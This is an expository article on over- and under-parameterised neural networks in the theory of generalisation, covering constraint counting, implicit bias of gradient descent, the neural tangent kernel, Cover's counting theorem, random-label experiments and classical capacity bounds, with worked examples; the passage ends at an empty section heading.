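# Over-parameterised and under-parameterised neural networks in the theory of generalisation

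## Fitting data as solving equations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them using examples, each pairing an input with a target, the answer the network should give. A network is over-parameterised when it has at least as many parameters as the examples impose conditions, and it can then usually fit the examples exactly in many different ways. With fewer parameters, it is under-parameterised and usually can't fit them exactly. The distinction matters for the theory of generalisation, which concerns why trained networks also give good answers on inputs outside the training set. Theorists worked out much of this theory for the over-parameterised case.

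The simplest networks that show both behaviours have one hidden layer. The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of m hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the m results plus one more bias:

f(x; θ) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

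The symbol θ denotes the list of all the parameters, and p denotes its length. Each hidden neuron has d input weights, a bias and an output weight, so p = m(d + 2) + 1. A network with ten inputs and fifty hidden neurons has 601 parameters. Some networks give several outputs per example, such as a score for each of ten classes, and Q denotes the number of outputs.

Given n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the squared error on one of them is (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², summed over the outputs if there are several. The training loss is the average of these errors. The population loss is the expected error on a new example from the same source, and a network generalises well when this loss is low. Nobody can compute the population loss directly, because the source is known only through samples. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of the field, describes the older statistical approach as a search for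 conditions under which the training loss is a reliable proxy for the population loss.

Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the training loss L. It starts from some θ, often random, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the list of derivatives of L with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. Letting the steps become infinitely small turns the sequence into a smooth path called gradient flow. Many theorems are about gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse than the discrete steps (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). The calculations below use half the sum of squared errors instead of the average, which changes the speed of training but does not change the path of the flow.

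A training loss of zero requires f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ for every example. This is a system of equations with the parameters as unknowns, and *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) bases its analysis on this view. Each example contributes one equation per output, so n examples and Q outputs give Qn equations, or constraints, in p unknowns. A network that satisfies them all interpolates the data, meaning it passes through every training point. By this count, a network is over-parameterised when p ≥ Qn and under-parameterised when p < Qn, although some authors count neurons or examples instead.

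The 601-parameter network has just enough parameters for 600 examples with one output each. With ten outputs, the network has 1,060 parameters, by the formula for fully connected networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), but the same 600 examples impose 6,000 constraints.

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for all but exceptional datasets, a network with fewer parameters than constraints (p < Qn) has no perfect fit. With more parameters than constraints, and again for all but exceptional datasets, the perfect fits either do not exist or form a smooth surface of dimension p − Qn. Adding parameters does not guarantee a perfect fit, since no number of them will fit two identical inputs with different targets.

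### One weight, three examples

Linear least squares shows both regimes in examples small enough to check by hand. Without the hidden layer and biases, the model is a single weight w times the input. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 1, 2 and 4, the first two examples require w = 1 and the third requires w = 4/3, so no value of w fits all three examples.

Half the sum of squared errors is ½[(w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² + (3w − 4)²]. Its derivative, 14w − 17, is zero only at w = 17/14, or about 1.214. At that weight, the predictions differ from the targets by 3/14, 6/14 and −5/14. The average squared error is 5/42, roughly 0.12, and further training cannot lower it.

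One step of gradient descent changes w by −η(14w − 17), which multiplies the distance from 17/14 by 1 − 14η. With η = 1/28, the distance halves at each step. A run from w = 100 is within 0.0001 of 17/14 after twenty steps. A run from w = 0 converges to the same value, because the solution does not depend on the starting weight.

*Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) gives the version for several weights, where X is the table with one training input per row and y is the list of targets. The steps add up to a geometric series whose limit is the textbook least-squares formula (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. In the example, XᵀX is 14 and Xᵀy is 17.

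### Two weights, one example

A linear model with two weights, trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5, has only one constraint, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The solutions form a line in the plane of weights, and every point on it, such as (5, 0), (1, 2) or (−1, 3), has zero training loss. Different points on the line give different functions. On the new input (2, −1), for example, the weights (1, 2) give 0, while (5, 0) gives 10.

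The gradient here is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input (1, 2), so gradient descent can move the weights only parallel to the input. Starting from (0, 0), the weights move in that direction until they reach the line of perfect fits at (1, 2). This is the point on the line nearest the origin, so it is the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector, here √5).

Gradient descent from (4, 0) reaches a different solution. The prediction starts at 4, which is 1 below the target, and adding t times (1, 2) to the weights raises it by 5t. So t must be 0.2, and descent reaches (4.2, 0.4). These weights also fit the data perfectly, but on the input (2, −1) they give 8, where the first run gave 0.

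The two endpoints differ by (3.2, −1.6), the part of the starting point (4, 0) perpendicular to the input. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this part as the component not "seen" by the data. The starting point determines it, and gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

This kind of preference, which comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss, is called an implicit bias. The earlier case of one weight and three examples had only one minimum, so no such preference was possible.

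### Why descent finds the nearest fit

The argument works for any number of weights and examples. Let rᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ be the error on example i. A gradient step on the linear model is

w ← w − η(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ)

Each training step changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the change lies in the inputs' span, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. The total displacement from the starting point w₀ therefore stays in that span, however many steps training takes.

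Suppose descent converges to a perfect fit w\*, and let w′ be any other perfect fit. Both give the same prediction on every training input, so (w′ − w\*)·xᵢ = 0 for each i. The difference w′ − w\* is therefore perpendicular to the whole span, and in particular to w\* − w₀. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

|w′ − w₀|² = |w′ − w\*|² + |w\* − w₀|²

No perfect fit is closer to w₀ than w\* is. Vardi states the result for gradient flow as convergence to the global minimum nearest the starting point. When training starts from zero, this is the global minimum with the smallest norm.

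*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves a version that holds even when no perfect fit exists. Gradient descent started from zero with a small enough step converges to the smallest-norm minimiser of the squared error. The same proof works because any two minimisers also make identical predictions on the training inputs. If the inputs span the whole space of weights, the only minimiser is the ordinary least-squares solution, and descent converges to it.

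The starting point can still matter when there are fewer weights than examples, because one weight may duplicate another. If we enter each of the three inputs from the first example twice, as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), there are two weights and three constraints, but every pair of weights that sums to 17/14 is equally good. Descent from zero splits the sum evenly, while descent from another starting point can split it differently.

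The fit with the smallest norm does not always predict well. If the true rule behind the example with input (1, 2) were "five times the first number", with weights (5, 0), the run from (4, 0) would end much nearer the truth than the run from zero. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) derives the smallest-norm fit for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a few at each step, and computes such fits for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Processing the images first with a wavelet filter raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%. Norms are comparable only between fits that use the same features, and even then a small norm helps only if it suits the task.

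### The Jacobian and the neural tangent kernel

When the parameters of a network with a hidden layer change very slightly, the change in its output is approximately a weighted sum of the output's derivatives with respect to those parameters. These derivatives play the role that the inputs played above, although the output itself is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the inputs.

The Jacobian J is a table of these derivatives, with Qn rows, one for each output on each training example, and p columns, one for each parameter. Changing the parameters by a small amount δ changes the training outputs by approximately Jδ. For the linear model, J is the table of inputs X.

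Let r now be the list of all Qn training errors. The gradient of half their sum of squares is Jᵀr, so under gradient flow the parameters move at the rate −Jᵀr. Multiplying by J gives the rate at which the errors themselves change:

dr/dt = −JJᵀr

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives this equation first for least squares and then, with the same algebra, for networks. JJᵀ is a Qn × Qn matrix. Each entry is the inner product of two parameter gradients, and it measures how much a small step that corrects one training output also shifts another. Jacot and colleagues gave the name neural tangent kernel (NTK) to the function that returns this inner product for any two inputs.

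The size of J limits what JJᵀ can do. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions in its output, and it cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of columns. J and JJᵀ have the same rank: if JJᵀv = 0, then vᵀJJᵀv, which is the squared length of Jᵀv, is zero as well, so Jᵀv = 0. Hence

rank(JJᵀ) = rank(J) ≤ min(p, Qn)

JJᵀ is invertible only if its rank is Qn, which requires p ≥ Qn. Under-parameterised systems have fewer parameters than this and so "are always rank deficient", as Liu and colleagues write. There are then at least Qn − p independent error vectors v for which JJᵀv = 0.

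Both worked examples show this effect. With two weights and the input (1, 2), J is the single row (1, 2) and JJᵀ is the number 5, so the error shrinks to zero like e⁻⁵ᵗ. With one weight and three examples, J is the column (1, 2, 3) and JJᵀ is a three-by-three matrix of rank one. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 14, so the part of the error proportional to (1, 2, 3) shrinks like e⁻¹⁴ᵗ, while the part at right angles to (1, 2, 3) does not change. The final errors found earlier, (3, 6, −5)/14, are at right angles to (1, 2, 3), since 1·3 + 2·6 − 3·5 = 0.

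Training stops where Jᵀr = 0, where r is the vector of training errors and J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. If JJᵀ is invertible at that point, r must be zero and the network fits every example, but if JJᵀ is singular, errors may remain. Proofs that gradient descent reaches zero loss therefore commonly begin by showing that JJᵀ is invertible. This is impossible for an under-parameterised network, because the rank of JJᵀ cannot exceed the number of parameters, and the network has fewer parameters than JJᵀ has rows.

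*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) studies networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a modulus M. It proves that the kernel of its regression network must be singular when the width m is below n/(3M). If each hidden neuron has 3M weights, this condition is p < n. The paper also shows that the kernel of a sufficiently wide network is likely to have full rank, given random starting weights of bounded size. Full rank is not certain because having enough parameters does not ensure that the rows of J are independent. For example, two identical training inputs produce two identical rows in J, which makes JJᵀ singular however many parameters the network has.

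In a linear model J is constant, so an error pattern that JJᵀ sends to zero remains throughout training. In a network J depends on the current parameters. Jacot and colleagues show that the kernel JJᵀ stays constant during training only in the limit of infinite width; at finite width it changes. Its maximum possible rank stays fixed, because that depends only on the numbers of rows and columns of J. But the error patterns that the kernel sends to zero can change during training, so an error that gradient flow cannot reduce at one moment may become reducible later.

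## What to count: neurons, parameters or constraints

Researchers use "under-parameterised" for several comparisons, and the same network can be under-parameterised by one and over-parameterised by another. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 200 neurons and one output, trained on 10,000 examples, has one hidden neuron for every 50 examples. But each hidden neuron has 100 input weights, so the hidden layer has 20,000 weights, and the biases and output weights bring the total to 20,401 parameters, about twice the number of examples.

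The table applies five comparisons to this network. The fourth row supposes that another network, with 50 hidden neurons, generated the targets.

| Comparison | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with examples | 200 and 10,000 | Under-parameterised |
| Parameters with constraints | 20,401 and 10,000 | Over-parameterised |
| Effective parameters (those with independent effects on the function) with constraints | At most 20,201 and 10,000 | Over-parameterised |
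| Neurons with neurons of the target network | 200 and 50 | Over-parameterised |
| Parameters with an unlimited supply of examples | 20,401 and infinity | Under-parameterised |

A theorem about one of these comparisons can be false for another, so it matters which one a paper uses.

### Neurons and examples

Comparing m with n is the right count when training changes only the output weights. Each example then produces m fixed numbers, one per hidden neuron, and the network's output is a linear function of them. Without an output bias, fitting all n examples exactly means solving n linear equations in m unknowns. If m ≥ n and the equations are independent, the output weights can fit any targets. If m < n, fitting arbitrary targets exactly requires changing the hidden weights too.

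Many theorems about training assume far more than n neurons. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, report that the best earlier guarantees of zero loss, under the usual random starting weights, needed a width that grows as n². *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) cites an earlier theorem whose width grows as n²⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million and n²⁴ is 10⁹⁶. Theorists call all these networks over-parameterised, but a theorem that requires 10⁹⁶ neurons gives no guarantee for a network with 200.

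### Parameters and constraints

Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent*, set the boundary between under- and over-parameterised networks at p = Qn, as the definitions above do. With ten outputs, the 200-neuron network would have 22,210 parameters and 100,000 constraints, so it would be under-parameterised by this count.

For fixed inputs, the network maps each list of p parameters to a list of Qn training outputs. If p < Qn, the map goes from a lower-dimensional space to a higher-dimensional one, and Sard's theorem, from differential topology, implies that its outputs fill zero volume if it is smooth enough. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, uses this to show that, for any inputs, an under-parameterised network with a continuously differentiable activation can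 fit almost no lists of targets exactly. If the targets contain independent random noise from a continuous distribution, such a network has zero probability of fitting them perfectly.

Targets with enough structure can be an exception. A straight line has two parameters but fits a million points exactly if they are collinear. Chen and Muñoz Ewald constructed zero-loss fits for under-parameterised ReLU networks on clustered data. They explain that these fits do not contradict their later impossibility result, which concerns unstructured data.

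Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, prove that a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and one output can fit any targets on n examples, for all but exceptional inputs, if m is even and md ≥ 2n. The result covers most activations in use, such as tanh, but not ReLU. For ReLU, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a width of about 4n/d is enough. Madden and Thrampoulidis also prove that a network with a continuously differentiable activation can't fit all targets if m(d + 2) < n. With 10,000 examples and 100 inputs, 200 tanh neurons are therefore enough and 98 are too few, but these results don't settle the widths in between.

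In deeper networks, the numbers of neurons and parameters differ even more. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them. Madden shows that with two or more hidden layers and a large number of examples, fitting arbitrary targets requires about √(2Qn) neurons, and about twice as many are sufficient. For a million examples with one output each, that is roughly 1,400 and 2,800 neurons. A deep network may therefore be able to fit all the examples even if it has far fewer neurons than examples.

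A network with enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly can still be hard to train. In *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, Chen and Moore (2025) construct perfect fits for sufficiently over-parameterised networks, but find that adding layers can reduce the rank of the Jacobian and so obstruct gradient descent.

### Networks with fewer than n neurons

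Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, 2021) study networks with one hidden layer and between n/d and n neurons, which they describe as "narrow but still overparameterized". They prove that a zero-loss solution exists with probability one if the number of neurons, m, is even and at least 2n/d, the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and the activation is a suitable smooth function, such as tanh. The 200-neuron network meets the width condition exactly, since 2 × 10,000/100 = 200.

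The proof starts from a network in which half of the hidden neurons have random weights and each of these has a copy with the opposite output weight. Each pair cancels, so the network's output is zero for every input. The Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights has md columns, but half of them duplicate the other half up to sign, so its rank is at most md/2. The rank can reach n only if m ≥ 2n/d, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it then does so with probability one. In the example, the 20,000 hidden weights give 10,000 independent directions, as many as there are training examples.

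Because the rank is n, small changes to the hidden weights can move the training outputs away from zero in any direction. One such change makes every output, say, a thousandth of its target. Multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 then gives a perfect fit. The hidden weights move only slightly, but the fit is impossible without that movement, because 200 output weights can't fit 10,000 arbitrary targets by themselves.

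As long as the hidden weights stay close to their starting values and no output weight is zero, the Jacobian keeps its full rank, so the gradient is zero only where the network fits the training data perfectly. This region therefore contains no poor local minima or saddle points (where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction).

That result covers only the neighbourhood, and poor minima may exist elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also do not prove that gradient descent stays nearby. In very wide networks, theorists can use the width to bound how far the weights move, but this argument fails for narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues say they do not know whether gradient descent reaches a global minimum in narrow networks. They mention that Amit Daniely proved in 2019 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits most of a set of random examples at a width near n/d. But they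 calculate that the required width can exceed n²/d unless n grows as a fixed power of d.

Zhang and colleagues therefore change the training problem. They keep the neurons in pairs with opposite output weights, prevent those weights from becoming too small or too unequal, and confine the hidden weights to a ball of radius ε around their starting values. Whenever a gradient step takes the weights outside the permitted region, the algorithm moves them back into it. They prove that every point satisfying the standard first-order conditions for a constrained minimum has a training loss of order ε², but not that the algorithm converges to such a point.

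The experiments used tanh networks of 20 to 1,200 neurons, trained on 1,000 synthetic examples with 200 inputs each. The constrained method reached a low training loss at every width, while ordinary gradient descent failed to do so in the narrow networks. Even the narrowest network had 4,000 hidden weights, four times the number of examples, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the failure. The runs that failed tended to stop where the Jacobian was close to losing full rank.

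The results on images were more mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 20 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. They narrowed its last block from 512 channels, the counterpart of neurons in this kind of network, to as few as 64, which removed up to 94% of the block's parameters. With constrained training, the test accuracy stayed close to that of the full-width network, but SGD did worse at the narrow widths. On the smaller image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, narrowing did little harm under SGD either, and the two methods performed about equally well.

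They also shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so that a network could fit them only by memorising. Constrained networks of 1,024 to 4,096 neurons reached training accuracies of 98.7% to 99.8%, but they did not compare these results with SGD. These networks are narrow only in the sense that they have fewer neurons than training images (m < n). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so even the smallest network has over three million input weights, while ten outputs per image would impose only 500,000 constraints under squared error.

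Madden and Thrampoulidis examined the rank argument in the existence proof and at first found inconsistencies they could not resolve. After corresponding with Zhang and colleagues, they attributed these to typing errors and a convoluted presentation. They concluded that the idea was correct and published a clearer version.

### Effective parameters

Some parameters duplicate the effects of others. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its output weight cancels the change. So although the neuron has d + 2 parameters, they can change the function in only d + 1 independent ways. For the 200-neuron ReLU network, subtracting one parameter per neuron reduces the count from 20,401 to 20,201.

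*A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) defines the effective number of parameters as the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function near the training inputs. The rank of the Jacobian on the training set doesn't measure this, because it can't exceed the number of training outputs, so the paper also includes how each parameter's effect changes as an input moves slightly in each of its d directions.

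Inactive neurons can lower the count much further. If the weighted sum that a ReLU neuron receives is negative on every training example, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the neuron's parameters are all zero and, in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent never changes those parameters. If 120 of the 200 neurons were inactive, the network would have at most 80 × 101 + 1 = 8,081 effective parameters, too few to fit 10,000 arbitrary targets, despite its 20,401 actual parameters.

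The activation function also matters. If it is linear, the network reduces to a linear function of the input plus a constant, so it has at most d + 1 effective parameters (101 in the example), however many hidden neurons there are.

In practice the correction may be small. Spigler and colleagues measured it in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, using MNIST digits reduced to ten numbers per image. The effective parameter count was lower than the actual count by only the number of hidden neurons, as expected from the rescaling symmetry, and random data gave the same result. The networks were fully connected, with layers of equal width and well-chosen starting weights. Spigler and colleagues expect a larger correction in networks with bottlenecks or poor starting weights.

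### Target networks and unlimited data

Some studies generate data with one network, the target, and train another, the student, to reproduce that data. In these studies, "over-parameterised" often means that the student has more neurons than the target, regardless of the number of examples. For example, *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) proves that training with a penalty on large weights recovers the target from a nearby starting point. The only condition on width is that the student has at least as many neurons as the target.

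A student network with 100 inputs and ten neurons has 1,021 parameters, so it is under-parameterised on 10,000 examples. Yet if a five-neuron target network produced the data, the student can fit them perfectly by copying the target and setting the output weights of its other five neurons to zero. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, assume that the student is at least as wide as the target, but call it over-parameterised only if it has at least as many parameters as there are examples.

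Luo and colleagues also call every finite network under-parameterised when the loss is an average over a continuous range of inputs instead of a finite sample. Each possible input then imposes a constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints but only finitely many parameters. The population loss is usually an average of this kind, and it can still be zero if the targets contain no noise and the network can represent the rule behind them. For language models, researchers use a finite version of this comparison, the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

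### When the right sign is enough

So far each constraint has been an equation, which is correct for regression with squared error. In classification with labels +1 and −1, the output may only need to have the right sign. The condition for the i-th example is then the inequality yᵢf(xᵢ) > 0. An equation usually lowers the dimension of the set of solutions by one. Such an inequality removes part of the set but leaves the dimension of the rest unchanged, so a classifier can often satisfy more conditions than it has parameters.

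In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many labellings of n input points a linear classifier can reproduce, out of the 2ⁿ possible. The classifier assigns labels by the sign of w·x. Suppose it has d weights and no bias, and that no d of the points are linearly dependent. Let C(n, d) be the number of labellings it can reproduce. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the derivation of C(n, d), which adds one point at a time.

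For a given labelling of the first n points, the new point can usually take only one label. It can take both if some boundary that separates the first n points correctly also passes through the new one, since a slight tilt then puts the new point on either side. Passing through the new point is one linear equation on the weights, which leaves d − 1 dimensions, so C(n, d − 1) labellings have this property. Hence

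C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

The solution is twice the sum of the first d binomial coefficients for n − 1. For four points in the plane, this gives 2(1 + 3) = 8, half of the 16 possible labellings.

The chance that a random labelling is separable is C(n, d)/2ⁿ, which equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when n ≤ d. When n = 2d it is one half, because 2d − 1 tosses are as likely to give fewer than d heads as to give d or more. A classifier with 100 weights can separate over 99.99% of the labellings of 150 points, but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 250 points.

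The drop around 2d becomes steeper as d grows. For any fixed positive ε, *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) gives an upper bound of e^(−δd), for some positive δ, on the chance that a random labelling of fewer than (2 − ε)d points is not separable. In this sense, a linear classifier can typically separate up to about twice as many random points as it has weights. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable if the points do not meet the independence condition.

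The same linear model can therefore succeed at classification and fail at regression on the same data. With 100 weights and 150 randomly labelled points, it can almost always give every output the right sign. But making every output exactly equal its label of +1 or −1 requires solving 150 equations in 100 unknowns, which is usually impossible.

Spigler and colleagues apply similar reasoning to deep networks, using a loss that is zero once yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Examples with yᵢf(xᵢ) > 1 do not restrict small changes in the parameters. As the network grows towards the size at which the loss first reaches zero, only the examples with yᵢf(xᵢ) < 1 act as equations, and there can be fewer than n of them. For ReLU networks, they argue that this size is at most about 4n parameters, although the argument relies on properties of the loss that they observed numerically and did not prove. The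 measured fitting threshold need not be at p = n, and it depends on the data as well as the number of examples.

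## Why so much theory assumes more parameters than constraints

Theorists' reasons for assuming p ≥ Qn build on one another. Experiments showed that ordinary image networks could fit even random labels, yet generalised well when trained on correct ones. A network with enough parameters can fit any targets exactly. Gradient descent reaches such a fit if the network's kernel JJᵀ stays invertible during training, and the kernel of a very wide network stays almost constant. Theorists must then explain which of the many perfect fits training finds, and why that one predicts well. Only some of these steps require more parameters than constraints.

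### Networks that fit random labels

The experiment, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. The researchers replaced every label with a random one and trained several networks by stochastic gradient descent, with the same settings they used for the correct labels. Inception and AlexNet in the table are image-recognition networks, scaled down for small images, and the other two are fully connected. None of these runs penalised large weights.

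| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

A random guess is right 10% of the time, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to new images. Fitting those labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the correct ones. With only some of the labels randomised, Inception still fitted the whole training set, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

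Changing only the labels increased Inception's gap between training and test accuracy from 14 to 90 percentage points. The network's size and training procedure alone therefore can't explain the smaller gap on correct labels.

With ten outputs per image, CIFAR-10 would impose 500,000 constraints under squared error, so all four networks are over-parameterised. The largest test in the same work used an under-parameterised network. A bigger version of Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels for ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) puts the size of that network at about 24 million parameters. That is 19 per photograph, but 1,000 outputs per photograph would impose 1.28 billion constraints under squared error, over 50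 times the number of parameters. The network could still memorise most of the labels because a classifier only has to give the assigned class the highest score. The puzzle therefore arises whether p is above or below Qn.

Theorists usually compared the number of parameters with the number of training examples, and by that measure practical image networks were heavily over-parameterised. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (2018) describes this as a key challenge for theory. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) mentions an image network with 100 times as many parameters as training examples.

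### Classical capacity bounds

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the older explanation of generalisation, which relies on a model's limited capacity to fit different labellings. The central property in this theory is uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, the training error is close to the expected error for every function the model can represent, including the one training finds.

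For classification with two labels, the VC dimension measures a model's capacity as the largest number of points on which the model can reproduce every labelling. A linear classifier with d weights and no bias has VC dimension d, because Cover's count C(n, d) equals 2ⁿ only when n ≤ d. Uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and a smaller dimension gives a tighter guarantee.

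A cruder calculation shows how such guarantees depend on p and n. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, a network with p parameters can represent at most 2^(32p) functions. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its error rate on n independent examples differs from its expected error rate by more than ε. The limit is 2e^(−2nε²). Multiplying by the number of functions bounds the chance that any of them has such a gap, and setting that bound to 5% gives

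ε = √((32p ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

With 1,000 parameters and a million examples, ε is about 0.105, so this under-parameterised network's training error is within 10.5 percentage points of its expected error, with 95% confidence, whatever the training method. For the smallest network in the table, ε is about 16, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

Finer measures of capacity have the same problem. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a model can match random labels of +1 and −1 at best, averaged over the labellings. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* points out that a network that fits random labels perfectly has a complexity close to 1, the highest possible value, so the resulting bound gives no useful guarantee about generalisation.

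Classical bounds are thus most useful for under-parameterised networks, and researchers still use them. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) describes bounds on the VC dimension as an established way to obtain generalisation results for regression with deep networks. But the gap between training and expected error can be small while both errors are large, since a network with too few parameters may fit both the training data and new data badly. The bounds also don't identify the function that training finds.

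### A perfect fit for any targets

The paper that reported the random-label experiment also constructs a ReLU network that can fit any targets on n distinct inputs. All n hidden neurons share d input weights, chosen so that the weighted sums of the inputs, z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ, are all different. Neuron j subtracts a threshold bⱼ from the weighted sum. The thresholds interleave with the sums, b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on, so neuron j is active only on example j and later ones. Each output weight can therefore be set in turn to fit its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The network has 2n + d parameters in total, made up of d shared weights, n thresholds and n output weights.

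It works on the earlier example with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and targets 1, 2 and 4, which no single weight could fit. With thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the output weights are 2, −2 and 4. For input 3, the output is 2 × 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.

For smooth activations, fitting arbitrary targets exactly requires p ≥ Qn, by the earlier argument from Sard's theorem. But as Du and colleagues note, the existence of a perfect fit doesn't explain why gradient descent finds one.

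### Why training reaches zero loss

Du and colleagues prove that it does for a wide ReLU network with one output and no biases. The output is the sum of aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) over the m hidden neurons, divided by √m. The output weights aⱼ are fixed random signs. Gradient flow trains only the md hidden weights, which start as independent standard normal numbers. The inputs have length 1, and no two are parallel.

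The proof begins with the equation for the training errors, dr/dt = −Hr, which holds for networks of every size. H is the kernel matrix JJᵀ, and its entry for examples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden neurons active on both.

As the width grows, the fraction approaches a fixed probability, and H approaches a fixed matrix H∞. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives its entries as

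xᵢ·xⱼ(π − θ) / 2π

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. For two perpendicular inputs, both eigenvalues of H∞ are 1/2. At 60 degrees they are 2/3 and 1/3, and as the inputs approach each other the smaller one falls to zero. Du and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

At finite width, the starting matrix H(0) differs randomly from H∞. If m is at least of order n²/λ₀², up to a logarithmic factor, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is very likely at least ¾λ₀. The proof needs enough parameters at this step because H(0) is singular for every choice of starting weights when md < n.

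Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2 during training. Then

d|r|²/dt = −2rᵀHr ≤ −λ₀|r|²

and the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). Wherever H is invertible, every stationary point is also a global minimum.

The remaining step is to show that the eigenvalue does not fall too far. Each neuron's weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)|r|, where r is the list of errors. Since r shrinks exponentially, the total distance each vector moves is at most of order √(n/m)|r(0)|/λ₀, where r(0) is the list of errors at the start.

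H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some example. A neuron that moves less than a distance R can switch only if its weighted sum started within R of zero. This has probability below R, so few neurons switch if R is small. Du and colleagues calculate that an R of order λ₀/n² keeps H's smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2, again with high probability.

The two claims now support each other. Until some neuron has moved as far as R, the errors shrink exponentially, and while they shrink, no neuron can move as far as R, provided that

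√(n/m)|r(0)|/λ₀ < R

The vector of starting errors has length of order √n, so the proof requires a width m of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. Du and colleagues extend the proof to gradient descent with small finite steps. They also extend it to gradient flow on both layers, which requires a slightly larger width.

The condition md ≥ n is needed only to make H invertible. The power n⁶ comes from keeping the neurons near their starting points, which depends on width. The distance each neuron has to move shrinks with width as 1/√m, because many small movements add up to the required change in output. A wide network with more examples than parameters can still keep its kernel nearly constant for a time, although the kernel is singular. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, use the kernel in this way.

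### Choosing among perfect fits

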